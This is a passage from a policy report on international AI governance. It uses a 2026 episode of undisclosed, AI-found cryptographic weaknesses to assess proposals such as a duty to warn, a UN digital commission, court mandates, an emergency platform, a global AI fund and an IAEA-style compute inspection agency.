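International law is stricter about some other dangers. A government that finds an outbreak which might become an international emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. States adopted a treaty on the early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Cryptographic weaknesses are harder to disclose because the disclosure itself can do damage. If the United States had described the mathematics to 192 governments, some of them would have used it to read their neighbours' messages. A duty to notify would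 have to tell states which kinds of system to replace, with what and how urgently, while keeping the method of attack secret, and even that warning would give attackers a hint about where to look.

**Judging the danger.** According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with a crisis of this kind. It also has an interest in reading foreign communications. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that many cryptographers distrust it for this reason, although it has been the most useful source of technical information. NIST, the civilian agency responsible for American encryption standards, put out one short statement that named no algorithm. Two well-known specialists pointed to the same widely used method, a 256-bit elliptic curve, but one inferred this from the NSA's guidance and the other had heard it from a source, so the public still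 does not know whether they are right.

Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, said that the discovery was new and valid. His statement is only a partly independent second opinion, because Britain is a close ally of the United States and had received its information from the Americans. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports fears among European officials and researchers that they will have to rely on American intelligence agencies to tell them whether their own infrastructure is secure.

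An independent judge would have needed to see the mathematics. In July, Anthropic had published other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), including one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anybody can check a complete attack by running the code. For a subtler speed-up, experts have to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one, even if a computer has checked the proof. The secret findings probably resemble the second kind, since a real attack would still need a great deal of computing. The Scientific Panel could have written a brief about them, but it has no right to see them and no facilities for handling secrets.

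**Coordinating repair.** The world was fairly lucky here because cryptographers from many countries had spent years developing post-quantum encryption in an open competition, which led to standards in 2024. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies called for faster adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by mid-2027. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

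Most people with up-to-date phones, whether in Nairobi or London, will get the repair automatically. Old bank terminals, hospital servers and identity cards are harder to fix. The ITU can advise a poor country on replacing them and the World Bank can lend it money, but no institution is responsible for finding the vulnerable equipment and making sure that somebody pays to replace it. A central bank can't tell which machines to replace first if it doesn't know which algorithm is weak. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could itself cause outages.

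Reports conflict on what the American government did about further research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause it, and Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people who say the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the government had already stopped the work and wanted a "first look" at future findings. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause. Restrictions might keep a dangerous method from thieves, though the companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Other governments have no say, although their citizens use the same encryption.

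The lack of these institutions has caused no visible harm in this case so far, and the secrecy may well have been right. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A modest duty to warn would have helped without exposing the method. States have had a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents since 2024, so they would only need to agree on when they must use it.

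### A Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization

In 2023 the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism proposed a commission with four responsibilities: human rights in the digital age, data governance, inclusive and sustainable digitalisation, and a "knowledge function" that would produce regular assessments. Companies and civil society would sit on it alongside governments, and it might absorb the Internet Governance Forum. A task force would write its terms of reference by 2025.

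The Board's model was the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, which prepared a landmark treaty on discrimination against women. The precedent is encouraging, but progress was slow. Governments set up the commission in 1946, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1979. The commission's members are all governments, whereas the Board wanted a broader membership and left the task force to work out who would decide what.

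Governments did not create the digital commission, and the Scientific Panel and the working group on data now do parts of its intended work separately. A single commission could have considered these subjects together, which would have helped small delegations. With funding, it would also have improved risk assessment and capacity building, two of the tasks listed in the table.

The forum would have done little to help with verification, emergencies or remedy. The Board hoped that multilateralism would "include and obligate" actors other than states, but a deliberative forum cannot oblige a company to do anything. In the cryptography case, a member could have asked the American delegate what the NSA knew, but the delegate could have declined to answer.

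### Wider mandates for international courts

The Board also asked states to consider letting the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) act on digital threats to peace and security. The courts do very different work, and a new list of subjects would not help either one much.

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its prosecutors have said that people can commit these crimes by digital means, for example by attacking hospital computers in a war. Before the court could prosecute a disinformation campaign as such, member states would have to add a new crime to its statute, and the amendment would bind only those that accepted it. The United States, China and Russia are not members. A broad crime of "disinformation" could also help governments that jail journalists justify doing so.

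The ICJ settles disputes between states and can already rule on any question of international law, including one about a cyberattack, but it usually lacks the states' consent. A state cannot take another to the court unless both have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and the first three states to ratify the cybercrime convention all opted out of that jurisdiction.

An easier option, which needs no new mandate, is for the General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. In July 2025 the judges replied that states have legal duties to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A similar opinion on dangerous AI might clarify what a government owes its neighbours when it knows that a company on its territory is taking a serious risk. The opinion would not be binding, but national judges could cite it.

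None of this would compensate the patient in Nairobi, because individuals cannot sue in the ICJ. The Board also urged governments to train judges, especially in developing countries, to handle digital disputes, a less ambitious request that is more useful to patients like her.

### The emergency platform

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed an emergency platform for crises too broad for any one agency. It would have been a set of procedures rather than a permanent organisation. When a complex global shock hit, the Secretary-General would have convened governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies, and asked each for specific commitments. The Board supported the idea and wanted its data hub to supply the platform with information.

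Many governments worried that the Secretary-General could use the platform to bypass them or interfere in their affairs. They left the platform out of the 2024 Pact for the Future and instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. Guterres could still contact everyone in a crisis, as any Secretary-General can, but no agreed procedure obliged them to respond.

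The platform would not have applied to the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, since nothing had yet gone wrong. But if criminals found the same mathematics and began to forge the digital signatures that banks and software companies use, payments might stop in forty countries within a day. National cyber agencies would do most of the technical work, and the Security Council could act only if its permanent members agreed about what was happening. Somebody would still have to find out which countries needed help, keep hospitals supplied and stop governments from blaming each other too early. The platform was a sensible answer to that problem and would have been cheap, but it would have been no use against a danger that must be stopped beforehand.

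### A global fund for AI

A fund would address the shortage of resources most directly. The AI Advisory Body estimated that building AI capacity in the countries that lack it would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. This was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Guterres was still asking for the fund in July 2026.

The United Nations report also shows how hard such money is to raise. The Joint SDG Fund, through which donors support UN work on the Sustainable Development Goals, received $57.7 million in 2023. The low estimate for the AI fund is about six times that. Companies and other private donors had given the Joint SDG Fund a total of $83,155 since 2017. The Joint SDG Fund's digital transformation programme had financed one $250,000 project and had a delivery rate of 2.27% at the end of 2023.

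A fund of $350 million a year, divided equally among the 118 countries missing from the AI Advisory Body's seven initiatives, would give each about $3 million. That would pay for thirty specialists at $100,000 each, including equipment, which is enough for a small but competent regulator. It would not pay for national AI models. The AI Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run, so the whole fund would cover five such runs.

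Trained staff could test products in local languages, investigate incidents and judge whether a warning from abroad deserves attention. They would still have no right to examine an unreleased model in California or Hangzhou. A fund is worth having, but it would mainly help countries cope with technology that others control.

### An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Guterres said he was favourable to the idea. States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If material is missing, they report to a board of 35 states, which can refer the matter to the Security Council.

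The IAEA's history is a partial answer to the AI Advisory Body's point that treaty obligations must come first. Governments founded the agency in 1957, and at first it inspected only what individual states agreed to. The treaty that gave it most of its inspection work followed in 1968. An AI agency could also start small, for instance by visiting data centres in states that volunteer.

Inspectors could establish some facts about AI much more easily than others:

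| What they inspect | What they could establish | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Whether registered chips are where the owner says | Smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Size and electricity use, partly from satellite images | What the computers are calculating |
| Training runs | Total computing, from the operator's logs | Small runs, and falsified logs |
| Finished models | Behaviour in agreed tests | Behaviour outside tests, and stolen copies |
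| Internal research | Little, without access to staff and files | Discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses |

Large training runs are the best target for inspection. A run of 10^26 calculations is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A chip that performs 10^15 calculations a second, and uses 40% of its capacity, completes about 3 × 10^21 in ninety days. The developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips to finish the run in that time, and that many are hard to hide. Over a year, it needs only about 8,000. If better methods cut the necessary computing to a third each year, after two years the ninety-day run would need only about 3,600 chips. An inspection agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each time it would have more sites to visit.

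Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than inspectors of AI models would. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, while nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. Plutonium also emits detectable radiation and, unlike a model, cannot be sent over the internet. Even so, inspection failed to stop North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

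An agency that counted chips would be better at checking an agreed limit on training than at discovering dangerous knowledge. In the cryptography case, it would have confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had many chips, which was already widely known. To learn about the weaknesses, its inspectors would have needed access to internal results, and each inspector with that access could have leaked them.

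An inspection agency would also need the United States and China as members, since they host most of the computing. It would have very little to inspect unless the two agreed on a limit. If they did, it would be the most valuable item on this list, because it would fill the gap in verification that the other proposals leave.

### One central body or many

Supporters of a central body can point to the confusion in December 2026, when a worried government had no single office to call. One organisation could also employ enough specialists to be effective, whereas ten agencies with three each would compete for the same people. Small states would benefit most, because they cannot follow the ITU, UNESCO, UNCTAD, the human rights office and half a dozen AI summits. A rich country can send someone to each and press its case wherever it has the most allies.

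The UN's own advisers favoured a network. The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism wanted global governance to become "less hierarchical", with decisions spread among many actors. The AI Advisory Body called for a "distributed architecture", according to a UN press release (2024), with a small office in the Secretariat to coordinate it. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) welcomed the prospect of the UN leading coordination in a "fractured ecosystem". Existing agencies know their subjects, and a health ministry will probably trust the WHO on medical AI more than a new digital authority. If a powerful state blocks one forum, work can continue in another.

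Chatham House suggests letting smaller coalitions move first, for example on detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and linking them through the UN's digital office. It admits that this could increase fragmentation if governments handle it badly. The UN already has a modest tool against duplication in its Digital Cooperation Portal, a public map of digital projects, but submitting projects is voluntary.

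Linking bodies can solve coordination problems, but it cannot create authority that none of them has. If the ITU, UNESCO and the digital office each lack the power to demand a company's test results, a committee of all three lacks it too. A central body would also lack it unless governments gave it new powers. The choice between one body and many therefore matters less than advocates of either tend to think, and the best answer varies by task. Emergency warnings should go to one body, because time is short. Standards can come from many bodies as long as they are compatible. Verification suits a specialised agency whose members include the states that have the computers.

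Budget cuts make either design harder. Members owed the UN roughly $1.6 billion in dues at the end of 2025. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and the AI fund alone would cost between a tenth and almost a third of that budget. A merger might save money on buildings and managers, but a central body would depend on one budget. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's budget, and assessments, training and incident reports could all stop at once if it withheld that money in a dispute over AI.

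A network is at less risk from any single decision, but it is more likely to decline slowly. The human rights office lost around 300 jobs in 2025, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, which would remove about 8% of UNESCO's budget. Agencies facing such losses protect their core programmes and compete for the same donors, and the staff who talk to other agencies are easy to cut. The UN would do better to pay properly for a few shared services, starting with one team that receives incident reports and passes on warnings, than to keep a small AI unit in every agency.
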